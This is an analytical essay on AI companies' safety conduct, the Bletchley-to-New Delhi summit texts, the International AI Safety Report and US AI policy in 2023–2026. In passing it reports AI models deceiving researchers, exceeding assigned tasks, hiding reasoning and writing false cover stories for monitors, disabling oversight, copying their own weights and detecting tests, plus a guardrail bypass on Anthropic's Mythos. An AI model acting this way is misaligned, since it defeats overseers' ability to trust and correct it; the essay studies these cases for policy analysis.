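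The filing's tone is more informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from a close reading that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and plays the danger down "quite a lot" to sound like a normal business. If he is right, Anthropic said least about extinction to investors, the audience it was trying to impress according to the marketing theory. That counts against the theory, but it doesn't reflect well on Anthropic, since people buying shares had the strongest claim to hear the full warning.

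If AI companies want regulation in order to keep out competitors, as critics allege, they should support rules when legislators propose them, and should prefer rules that are easy for a large company to meet. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety plans from developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train and made it easier for the state to sue them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk supported the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

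The bill spared small developers and burdened the largest, so it offered incumbents little protection from newcomers. OpenAI's opposition is therefore some evidence against the view that the company wants regulation of any kind. It fits better with the possibility that OpenAI likes to be seen asking for rules but dislikes the specific rules lawmakers propose. OpenAI said it opposed the bill because frontier AI should be a federal matter, but by 2025 Altman also opposed requiring federal approval before release.

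Anthropic's proposals of November 2026 are harder to explain as a bid for protection. Mowshowitz recounts that Amodei opposes both a federal law that would broadly override the states' AI laws and any weakening of companies' liability for harm. A company seeking lenient rules would want both. Amodei also asks for a legal limit on using new models to build their successors. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic's business plan depends on that use, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Some of Amodei's other requests do suit Anthropic. Mandatory testing is easier to afford for a company worth over a trillion dollars than for a start-up, and he backs three bills intended to hold back Chinese competitors. On balance, though, the package would restrict Anthropic more than a lobbyist for its shareholders would choose.

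### A shelved model and a six-week delay

In late September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In tests, the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions outside its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal account cited in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at working without human help.

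Shelving the model was a real but fairly small sacrifice. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before, so customers already had new products, and a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. A company that cared nothing about extinction might also have shelved the model, because an assistant that lies and exceeds its instructions is a bad product. If markets punish misaligned agents, as Mark Zuckerberg argues, such a company would be expected to make the same decision. The episode is good evidence that OpenAI's safety tests can stop a release, but weak evidence of what Altman believes about catastrophe.

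Anthropic's measures went further. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, from November to January at the earliest. The aim was to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which Amodei says no incident prompted the decision. Amodei writes that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard "than we had at that time", which amounts to admitting that its existing precautions were not good enough for the next model.

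According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Anthropic has taken several other measures alongside the delay. It has stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, which has delayed some launches. It has moved dozens of technical staff from building models to alignment and security, and is moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior capabilities leads. It will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on better models. These measures suggest that the company worries most about misuse, theft and loss of control. The filters and security work address the first two, while the alignment work and the 14-day wait address the third.

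*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how much these measures would slow AI progress, using a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The pretraining delay alone would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, an estimate the group thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. The 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

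Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same group's model separately and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delay is short because a company barred from using its newest AI model for research can still use the previous one, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not provide that much time.

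These estimates measure how much time the world gains, but only what Anthropic gives up bears on its sincerity. A six-week delay could seriously hurt a company if a competitor used it to win its customers, even if the delay barely changed when dangerous AI arrived. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The two-to-three-day figure also doesn't measure whether the weights will be safer in January, which was the delay's main purpose.

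Still, Anthropic is slowing down from a very fast pace. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the company's internal data in the autumn and estimated that it was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. If the central estimate held for a year and Anthropic made no progress for six weeks of it, the other 46 weeks would still bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the earlier pace.

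It is also unclear whether the delay cost Anthropic anything. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, eleven days after a listing that raised $81 billion. If investors reward companies for slowing down, a company that doesn't believe its own warnings could slow down too, just as dishonest sellers can offer the $1,000 warranty. But the announcement may not have caused the rise. 정 (2026), in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*, mentions investors buying cheaply after the shares had fallen below their offer price, and a broad rally in which Alphabet gained 7.4%. An Anthropic spokesperson had also told Axios about delays to pretraining six days before the announcement. And management chose the delay before it could know how the market would react. According to Mowshowitz,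 Anthropic's prospectus a few weeks before had treated pacing as useful only if the whole industry did it. Either the company changed its mind within weeks or it was already prepared to do more than it had told investors.

### Spending, lobbying and the Seoul promises

The companies have meanwhile continued to build. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about six times the cash it had on hand, and expects it to need more. Google DeepMind's chair endorsed Amodei's first essay on pacing in September. Constantin notes that the day before the second essay appeared, the company credited self-improvement for the latest leap in its Gemini models.

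The companies' spending doesn't prove that their warnings are insincere, though critics often treat it as proof. Amodei has always said that powerful AI is coming anyway and that careful companies should be at the frontier. Someone who believed this would spend the money, but so would someone who thought the danger was a myth. The spending is evidence that company leaders don't think disaster is likely soon whatever anyone does, because nobody who thought so would sign contracts that take years to pay off.

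Political donations are more revealing, because donors choose what they fund. In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that launched with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favour strict state AI laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a safety bill for frontier models. Meta set up its own political funds. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Brockman gave as an individual, so his donation is not evidence of Altman's views, but it shows that OpenAI's leaders were not united behind the kind of rules Altman had once requested.

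The companies have also made promises that outsiders can check. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025 defining what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. By the end of 2025, twelve of the twenty had published a framework.

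Lily Stelling and colleagues scored those twelve in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), using 65 criteria from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ran from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice from each of its competitors would have reached 52%. Hardly any company had quantified the risk it would tolerate or specified which capabilities would make it pause. The criteria are stricter than the commitments the companies signed, so a score of 35% does not mean that a company broke two thirds of its promises. But the missing thresholds were the core of the Seoul text, and without them nobody can tell when a company has to stop.

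In 2023 Anthropic pledged not to train more capable models unless its safeguards were adequate. In February 2026, Time reported, it dropped that pledge, arguing that stopping alone would help nobody while competitors carried on. Nine months later it delayed a training run because its safeguards were not adequate. Anthropic has therefore recently acted more cautiously than its written policy requires, but this caution depends on the judgement of a few executives, who could decide differently next time.

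### Staff and management

Employees of AI companies see test results that outsiders do not, and many of them are more worried than their employers' conduct suggests. In July 2026, staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other laboratories published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. In its central sentence, they wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks (quoted in Reece, 2026). The signatories included OpenAI's head of safety and the head of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product, so the concern was not confined to safety teams. At that stage, OpenAI differed from the staff mostly about timing, replying that the world might need to pace development "at some point in the future" (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

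By November the disagreement was sharper. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released. In tests, the models had been difficult or impossible to contain, and some had hidden their reasoning or written a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted to stop training new models. Several employees thought executives no longer understood how severe the risks were, and some feared executives would put profits first.

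OpenAI answered that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that it might hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage. Six days later it announced the delay and the staff transfers.

People who talk to reporters are probably more alarmed than their colleagues, and two dozen sources cannot show how many employees agree with them. But their alarm is hard to explain as marketing. Many employees hold shares that would lose value if their company stopped releasing models, and they can be fired for leaking to the press. Resigning, as Jacob Coxon did in September, is a greater sacrifice still. Coxon spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of its listing, and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that other prominent safety researchers have also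 broken with the company. Days before the listing, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, whose statement Amodei had signed in 2023, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory.

OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers has made it harder to know what its staff think. On 9 October it announced that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI says that an investigation found the three had broken its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to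 METR was the job.

Both accounts could be partly true, since a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while raising a legitimate concern. The three also wrote that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. If they are right, silence among the remaining staff no longer indicates confidence. The employees who still spoke to Axios in November took a greater risk than they would have in the summer, so their testimony is somewhat more credible.

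### How much the conduct proves

A rough calculation, in which every number is a judgement, shows how far this evidence should shift an outsider's view. The outsider starts at even odds that a company's leaders sincerely believe their technology could well cause a catastrophe. A sincere company might have taken Anthropic's November measures with a probability of 0.4, and an insincere one seeking good publicity with a probability of 0.15, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.7. The soft language in the prospectus and the abandoned pledge count against sincerity, with a combined ratio of perhaps 0.75. The product of the two ratios is about 2, which raises the probability of sincerity from 50% to about 67%.

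For OpenAI, the shelved model might have a likelihood ratio of 1.2, and the opposition to SB 1047 together with Brockman's political donation might have one of 0.6. Multiplying them gives about 0.7, which lowers the probability from 50% to roughly 42%. These figures leave out everything the leaders have said, and Altman's warning from before OpenAI existed is a good reason to start well above 50% in his case. The conduct shifts the probability only moderately for either company, because most of what they did in 2026 would also have made sense for a business that wanted reliable products and a good reputation.

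January will be a better test. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety. If Anthropic kept waiting while OpenAI and Google trained larger models and its own share price fell, the likelihood ratio would be far above 2.7, since a company that doubted the danger would have little reason to keep waiting under those conditions.

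## What did governments agree at the summits from Bletchley to New Delhi?

Between November 2023 and February 2026, governments held four summits on AI, at Bletchley Park in England and then in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Each produced a text that dozens of countries endorsed. None is binding, so a signature alone commits a government to very little. But officials bargain over the wording, so the changes from one text to the next show what governments were willing to say together at the time.

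| | Endorsed by | Missing | Worst harm named | On loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | No major AI power | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "unintended issues of control" |
| Seoul (ministers), May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | China | "severe risks" | Models that "evade human oversight" |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | United States, United Kingdom | Risks to "information integrity" | Nothing |
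| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | No major AI power | None, only "potential security aspects" | Nothing |

The New Delhi text does not contain the words "risk", "safety" or "harm". Governments may have stopped believing in the danger, or they may never have agreed on much and the wording of the 2023 Bletchley declaration hid that.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

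Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, called the first summit on frontier AI safety and invited China despite objections from within his own party. The UK government published the resulting agreement as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). In its best-known sentence, the signatories saw in the most advanced models' capabilities the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They attributed the risks to misuse or to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and were most concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation.

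The wording made this easy for both the United States and China to accept. The word "potential" meant that governments had to agree only that a catastrophe is possible, which is hard to deny when, as the signatories admit, nobody fully understands the technology. "Either deliberate or unintentional" covers both misuse and loss of control, so a government that feared only one of them could sign. The signatories accused no country and committed themselves to almost nothing. They resolved to act "as appropriate", and twice allowed for differences in "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks".

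Neither government had to change its position much to sign the declaration. Two days before the summit, President Biden had signed an executive order that required developers to report safety tests of their most powerful models. In October, China had published an initiative on AI governance that called for AI to stay under human control. The declaration also covered other concerns of each government. Vice President Kamala Harris argued in London that week that present harms, such as faulty or biased algorithms, deserved attention alongside existential ones, and the declaration lists bias, privacy and fairness among the issues to address. Wu Zhaohui, who led the Chinese delegation, insisted that all countries had an equal right to develop and use AI, and the declaration welcomes policies that help developing countries build their capacity.

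The Bletchley text reaches the first of the four levels of agreement and part of the second. It gives no estimate of how likely a catastrophe is or when one might happen. It also does not define "catastrophic", which could mean an attack that kills thousands or the end of humanity. It does not use the word "extinction", which appeared in a statement that hundreds of scientists and executives had signed five months earlier.

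British officials claimed more than this. On the first day, the UK government (2023) announced an agreement "establishing a shared understanding" of the opportunities and risks. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) went further, describing a "shared consensus". But the declaration itself put "building a shared scientific and evidence-based understanding" of the risks on its agenda, as something the signatories still had to do.

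On the second day, a smaller group met to discuss how governments and developers could work together on testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, but not China. China was therefore included only in the vague agreement, and the practical work went to American allies and American companies, with a few exceptions such as France's Mistral.

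### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit. They made innovation and inclusivity equal goals with safety, and the meeting's name no longer included "safety". On the first day, leaders representing the same ten countries and the EU that had discussed testing at Bletchley signed a general declaration that names no severe harm. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a more detailed statement, which the Australian government reproduces in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

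The ministers in Seoul replaced "catastrophic" with the weaker "severe", but they were far more exact about what they feared. A model might "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making or using chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight through "safeguard circumvention, manipulation and deception, or autonomous replication and adaptation" that no human had approved. The Bletchley phrase "issues of control" could refer to a chatbot that ignores its instructions, whereas the Seoul wording clearly describes a system that deceives the people in charge of it or copies itself elsewhere. None of the other three texts brought so many governments so close to agreeing on which danger they meant.

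They also promised to work on thresholds, the levels at which a model's risks would be severe without extra safeguards. For example, a government might set a threshold at a model that enables an untrained person to complete one of the steps in making a pathogen that normally require a specialist. To agree on a threshold, governments would have to decide how to test for it and how much danger to tolerate. The ministers hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. The UK government, a co-host, made this promise the headline of its own account, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

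China, one of the two governments that matter most, did not sign the most precise text of the summit series. Brazil and Ireland did not sign either, though Ireland's absence matters less because the EU signed. It isn't clear whether China objected to the content or to a process that American allies dominated.

### Paris, February 2025

France named its meeting the AI Action Summit and chaired it together with India. The February statement, which is separate from the Paris declaration of November 2026, has 60 signatories, including China, in the version published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025). The signatories praise the earlier summits for advancing cooperation on safety and "note" the voluntary commitments that came out of them. They also say they will "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity", the only risk the statement names. The statement does not mention the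 weapons, evasion of oversight or thresholds from Seoul.

The French hosts focused on other subjects. The signatories discussed AI's energy use, which no earlier summit had done, and planned a network of observatories to study its effects on jobs. They also wanted to avoid market concentration and support AI in the public interest. The French Ministry for Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025) reports that 91 partners, including 37 technology companies, formed a coalition on AI and the environment alongside the summit. The statement still turned out to matter for loss of control, because in it the signatories reaffirmed their commitment to create a scientific panel at the UN. The General Assembly established the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI that August, and the panel's first brief, on the Hugging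 Face breach, concluded that safeguards were falling behind capabilities.

The organisers had serious reasons for changing the subject, some of them commercial. The French presidency's background note, reproduced by IEU Monitoring (2025), sets out a strategy to attract the industry to Europe and build "international artificial intelligence champions". A continent with no leading developer has little influence over how anyone builds AI, so a government that cared about safety could also want such companies. The French also argued that safety and growth support each other. In a joint foreword to Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the French minister Clara Chappaz and her British counterpart Peter Kyle wrote that nobody would adopt the technology without safety, because "safety brings trust!" The broader agenda also drew more than twice as many countries as the Seoul summit had.

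These are good reasons for adding subjects, but they don't explain why the old ones were dropped, since the ministers at Seoul had covered weapons, deception, small businesses and the digital divide in a single statement. It is more likely that the hosts wanted the summit to attract investment, which a paragraph on machines escaping human control would not have helped to do. President Macron opened the summit with the news of €109 billion for AI in France.

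The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's statement (Business Standard, 2025) and gave opposing reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry, while a British government spokesman complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little about national security. Sceptics thought Britain was simply following the United States, but the prime minister's spokesman replied that he was not aware of the American reasons.

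The British explanation looked more credible three days later, when Kyle renamed the country's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and leave bias and free speech to others. It still paid for research on loss of control, which suggests it had not dismissed that danger, though many people took the new name as a sign that Britain cared less about the dangers of advanced AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reproduces tests that the institute published in 2025, under its new name, of whether models can carry out the steps needed to copy themselves to other computers. The models were good at obtaining computing power and uneven at the rest.

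Safety researchers were disappointed by the summit. Dario Amodei called it a "missed opportunity" and wrote that AI might be comparable to a new country of highly intelligent people by 2026 or 2027. Yoshua Bengio, who had delivered the first full edition of the safety report two weeks earlier, said that leaders needed to take the risks much more seriously. Their criticism was fair on timing, because the statement gives no sign that governments thought they might have only a few years. But they assumed that stronger wording would have changed something, although the strong wording agreed in Seoul had changed nothing.

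### New Delhi, February 2026

India called the fourth meeting the AI Impact Summit and organised it around seven pillars, including skills, science, energy efficiency and "democratizing AI resources". Fortune (2026) reports that many participants hoped to stop the benefits of AI from ending up with a handful of American and Chinese companies. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister responsible, considered the main achievement to be that everyone had accepted the aim of bringing AI to all of society (The Week, 2026).

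The official text of the New Delhi declaration (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026) has one paragraph on security. In the 2023 Bletchley declaration, governments had called "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" especially urgent. In New Delhi, they noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects" remains important. The same paragraph endorses "industry-led voluntary measures", and the word "voluntary" appears ten times in the declaration. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in it.

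The New Delhi text contains nothing that could lead to regulation. This helps to explain why the United States, which had refused the Paris text, endorsed this one along with China and Russia. Britain's signature is harder to reconcile with its complaint the year before, because the New Delhi text is hardly stronger on national security than the Paris one. On 10 February, more than a week before the summit ended, the Council of the EU circulated a nearly identical revised draft as *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), so the wording was not a last-minute compromise.

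*Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes the meeting as a decisive shift from "theoretical hazards" to spreading AI's benefits. The shift was smaller for many of the governments there, because access had been their priority all along. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives some of the reasons. More than half of working-age people in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates use AI, compared with fewer than one in ten in many lower-income economies. One study it cites estimates that AI could add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income ones. AI may also do the office work that companies now send abroad, which would close off one way poorer countries have developed.

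A government can put access to AI first and still believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. Suppose a country with no frontier developer and no chip factory thinks there is a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050. If its diplomats pressed for safety at every summit, they might bring that down to 4.999%. If they pressed for cheap computing power instead, they might get some for the country's hospitals and universities. The numbers are invented, but any government in that position would face the same choice, and its priorities would be better evidence of its influence than of its beliefs. In his foreword to the 2026 report, Vaishnaw treats the two aims as connected. He writes that for India and the Global South, safety is "closely tied to inclusion", and calls for fair access to computing power and for "responsible openness" of models.

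The two aims can conflict over open models, though. These are the cheapest way for a poor country to get advanced AI, but nobody can withdraw a dangerous model once it is released. Poorer countries would also suffer from a global catastrophe as much as anyone, with fewer resources to recover. Ninety governments acting together would have far more influence than one. The New Delhi declaration names no risks, so it doesn't discuss any of this.

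### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a scientific report, which has outlasted their written consensus. An interim version came out in time for Seoul, the first full edition in January 2025, just before Paris, and the second in February 2026, just before New Delhi. Bengio has chaired the report throughout.

Independent writers draft the report, more than 30 of them for the second edition. Outside specialists review early drafts. The writers then send a consolidated draft to senior scientists, companies, civil society groups and a panel of experts nominated by governments and international bodies, and take up comments "where appropriate". The nominees advise but have no veto. At the UN's climate panel, by contrast, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Because the AI report needs no such approval, its writers can say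 things a government might dislike, but no government has accepted what they say. Both editions carry a disclaimer that the report does not necessarily represent the views of any of the governments that supported it.

Experts disagreed about loss of control from the beginning. The two main questions, according to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), were whether developers would soon build agents capable enough to pose this risk and whether safeguards would be ready in time. Some researchers thought there had been little progress towards the kind of AI that others feared. The report warned that expert opinion could not replace research, which was scarce.

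In the January 2025 edition, some experts considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others gave it a modest likelihood but thought its severity deserved attention. They agreed that existing systems could not cause it. Bengio and colleagues thought AI was unlikely to gain the necessary capabilities within several years unless progress was extremely rapid, in which case they could not rule it out.

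The second edition draws on more evidence. In laboratory tests, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. In at least one study, a model copied what it had been told were its own weights to a new server. Models had also become better at recognising when they were being tested, which makes the tests less reliable. The second edition still concludes that no current system could cause loss of control. Agents failed at long tasks and lost track of what they were doing, although the length of the tasks they could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

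That assessment relies on evidence from before December 2025, and parts of it are now out of date. In the breach at Hugging Face the following summer, agents kept up an attack for weeks, so they could evidently manage a long task.

Both editions include the same sentence saying that policymakers must prepare for "a risk whose likelihood, nature, and timing remains unusually ambiguous". The Bletchley Declaration had left agreement on all three open. Two years after governments asked for a shared scientific understanding, their scientists could describe the disagreement much better but hadn't resolved it. A minister who read all the editions would find support both for treating loss of control as urgent and for leaving it to a successor.

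The report narrowed its scope while the summits broadened theirs. The 2026 edition covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, which the first edition had included. In his foreword to the 2026 edition, Vaishnaw commends tests of models, thresholds for dangerous capabilities and commitments to act once a model crosses them. Later the same month, he presented a declaration that contains none of these.

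### Lost belief or shallow agreement?

Most of these governments still pay attention to the danger, which suggests that they still believe in it. The United States is largely an exception. The administration that signed at Bletchley and Seoul left office in January 2025, and its successor refused to sign the Paris text and has no nominee on the 2026 report's expert panel. The other 29 countries that nominated someone for the first edition did so again for the second, according to the chair's page on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. China is among them, as is Britain, where the institute's work on loss of control continued after the government changed in July 2024.

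The lists of signatories are also hard to reconcile with a general loss of belief in catastrophic risk. Nineteen countries endorsed all four texts, counting New Zealand, which joined the Bletchley Declaration a year late. They include India under Narendra Modi, France under Emmanuel Macron and Italy under Giorgia Meloni, all of whom held office throughout. These three governments signed a text that mentioned "catastrophic harm" in 2023 and one without the word "risk" in 2026. It is more likely that their beliefs had little to do with either signature than that they all changed their minds.

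Suppose a government that feared a catastrophe would have endorsed the New Delhi text with a probability of 0.9, because the text is harmless and a refusal would have offended India, and a government without such fears would have endorsed it with a probability of 0.95. The likelihood ratio is then about 0.95, so an endorsement is almost no evidence that a government had stopped fearing a catastrophe. If a worried government would have signed at Bletchley in 2023 with a probability of 0.95 and an indifferent one with a probability of 0.8, the ratio is only about 1.2. These figures are guesses, but neither indifferent governments at Bletchley nor worried ones at New Delhi had much reason to refuse.

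The biggest change from summit to summit was the host. Britain wanted to discuss safety, France investment and India access, and each summit's text reflected its host's priority. The 2023 agreement was therefore shallow, in that it depended on which country was hosting.

That verdict is too harsh on Seoul, where 27 countries described loss of control in terms a safety researcher could accept. It also leaves out the report and the testing institutes, which still exist. Some governments did begin to build a more detailed agreement, without China. They let it lapse when the next step was to set thresholds, which would have obliged them to say how much danger was too much and perhaps to stop a company that exceeded it. Neither the Paris text nor the New Delhi text contains a threshold, and the governments that had promised to work on thresholds gave no explanation in either.

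## How does the US government see the risk?

Joe Biden's officials signed the AI summit texts at Bletchley and Seoul, and Donald Trump's refused to sign the one in Paris. Domestic policy also changed under Trump, but less consistently. In June 2026, his administration, which had promised to leave AI companies alone, forced one of them to withdraw its best models. Three months later, Trump called the danger a hoax.

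### From safety to opportunity

In 2023, American policy recognised loss of control as a risk alongside misuse. Biden's *Executive Order 14110* said AI had potential for "both promise and peril". Its definition of the models whose safety tests developers had to report lists three dangers: helping amateurs make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

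Three weeks later in Paris, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He added that safety concerns did not all "go out the window", but he neither described an extreme harm nor denied that one was possible. He also argued, as he has since, that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, officials should check whether the rules would protect the public or the company. That May he told Ross Douthat he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which AI can end up killing everyone, so he knew the case for alarm.

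In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks". This favours risks that testers can demonstrate, such as a model finding flaws in software, over those that are much harder to demonstrate in advance, such as a future model escaping its developers. The centre has continued to test models. Anthropic and OpenAI have submitted theirs voluntarily since 2024, and many other leading laboratories have joined them, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank in Florida.

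The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, is mostly about building AI faster. It also warns that the most powerful systems may soon pose new national security risks through cyberattacks and weapons, and it calls for stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA. The plan acknowledges that researchers poorly understand how frontier models work inside. It asks the Pentagon's research agency to fund work on interpreting and controlling them, on the grounds that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence. A safety researcher would welcome the funding, but the plan treats control mainly as a matter of reliability and gives less attention to the risk that humanity could lose it.

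### An order in June, and a letter ten days later

Anthropic's Claude Mythos changed the administration's behaviour. The model's skill at hacking had worried officials in Washington and Brussels since April 2026 (PPC Land, 2026). Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but put it off, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. Mitchell (2026) adds in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that Trump had reportedly heard from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other figures in the technology industry.

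The president signed a revised version on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under this order, the director of the National Security Agency uses secret tests of "advanced cyber capabilities" to decide which models count as covered frontier models. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. Many press accounts describe this as a review before public release, but public release could come after the release to partners. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) recounts that the May draft had allowed 90 days and that some in the industry had wanted 14.

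The order is voluntary and explicitly does not authorise a licensing system. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the White House also denied on social media that it was overseeing AI models at all, calling such oversight "government overreach". Even so, Senator Bernie Sanders welcomed that Trump had "finally acknowledged AI poses a real threat", California Insider reports, though he thought the order did almost nothing about it.

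On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could use its Mythos and Fable models, including foreigners on Anthropic's own staff in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everybody. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick reportedly acted because an American company had told senior officials that researchers had found a way round the models' guardrails, which gave access to hacking abilities such as finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them.

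Lutnick relied partly on a rule against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The law firm accepts that the concern about such exports had a factual basis, but says it is unprecedented to require a licence worldwide on those grounds.

Two weeks later, he let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes this second letter, in which he referred to "diversion risks", meaning the risk that the model would reach the wrong people. According to the German broadcaster DW, he lifted the remaining controls after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for and fix security risks. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Meanwhile, OpenAI had restricted its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.

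Critics on both the right and the left concluded that the United States now had a licensing system in all but name. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued this from the right in June, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) later did so from the left. Officials reportedly finished the framework for the 2 June order in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still could not establish which models the framework covered.

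### The danger the government acted on

The administration took political and economic risks to deal with this danger, so its concern was sincere. But the concern was narrower than Sanders suggested. The following table compares the harms named in recent American texts.

| | Cyberattacks | Chemical or biological weapons | AI that evades human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
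| AI Action Plan, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Only as a subject for research |
| Trump's order, June 2026 | Yes | No | No |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The export controls also targeted misuse, because they sorted users by nationality. That could keep a very good hacking tool from a Chinese spy, but it would do little to stop an AI system from escaping human control, which could happen in an American data centre with only American staff present. The first organisations to regain access to Mythos 5 included operators of critical infrastructure, a category that covers power grids and water systems. Officials who feared that the model would act on its own would probably have restored those operators' access last.

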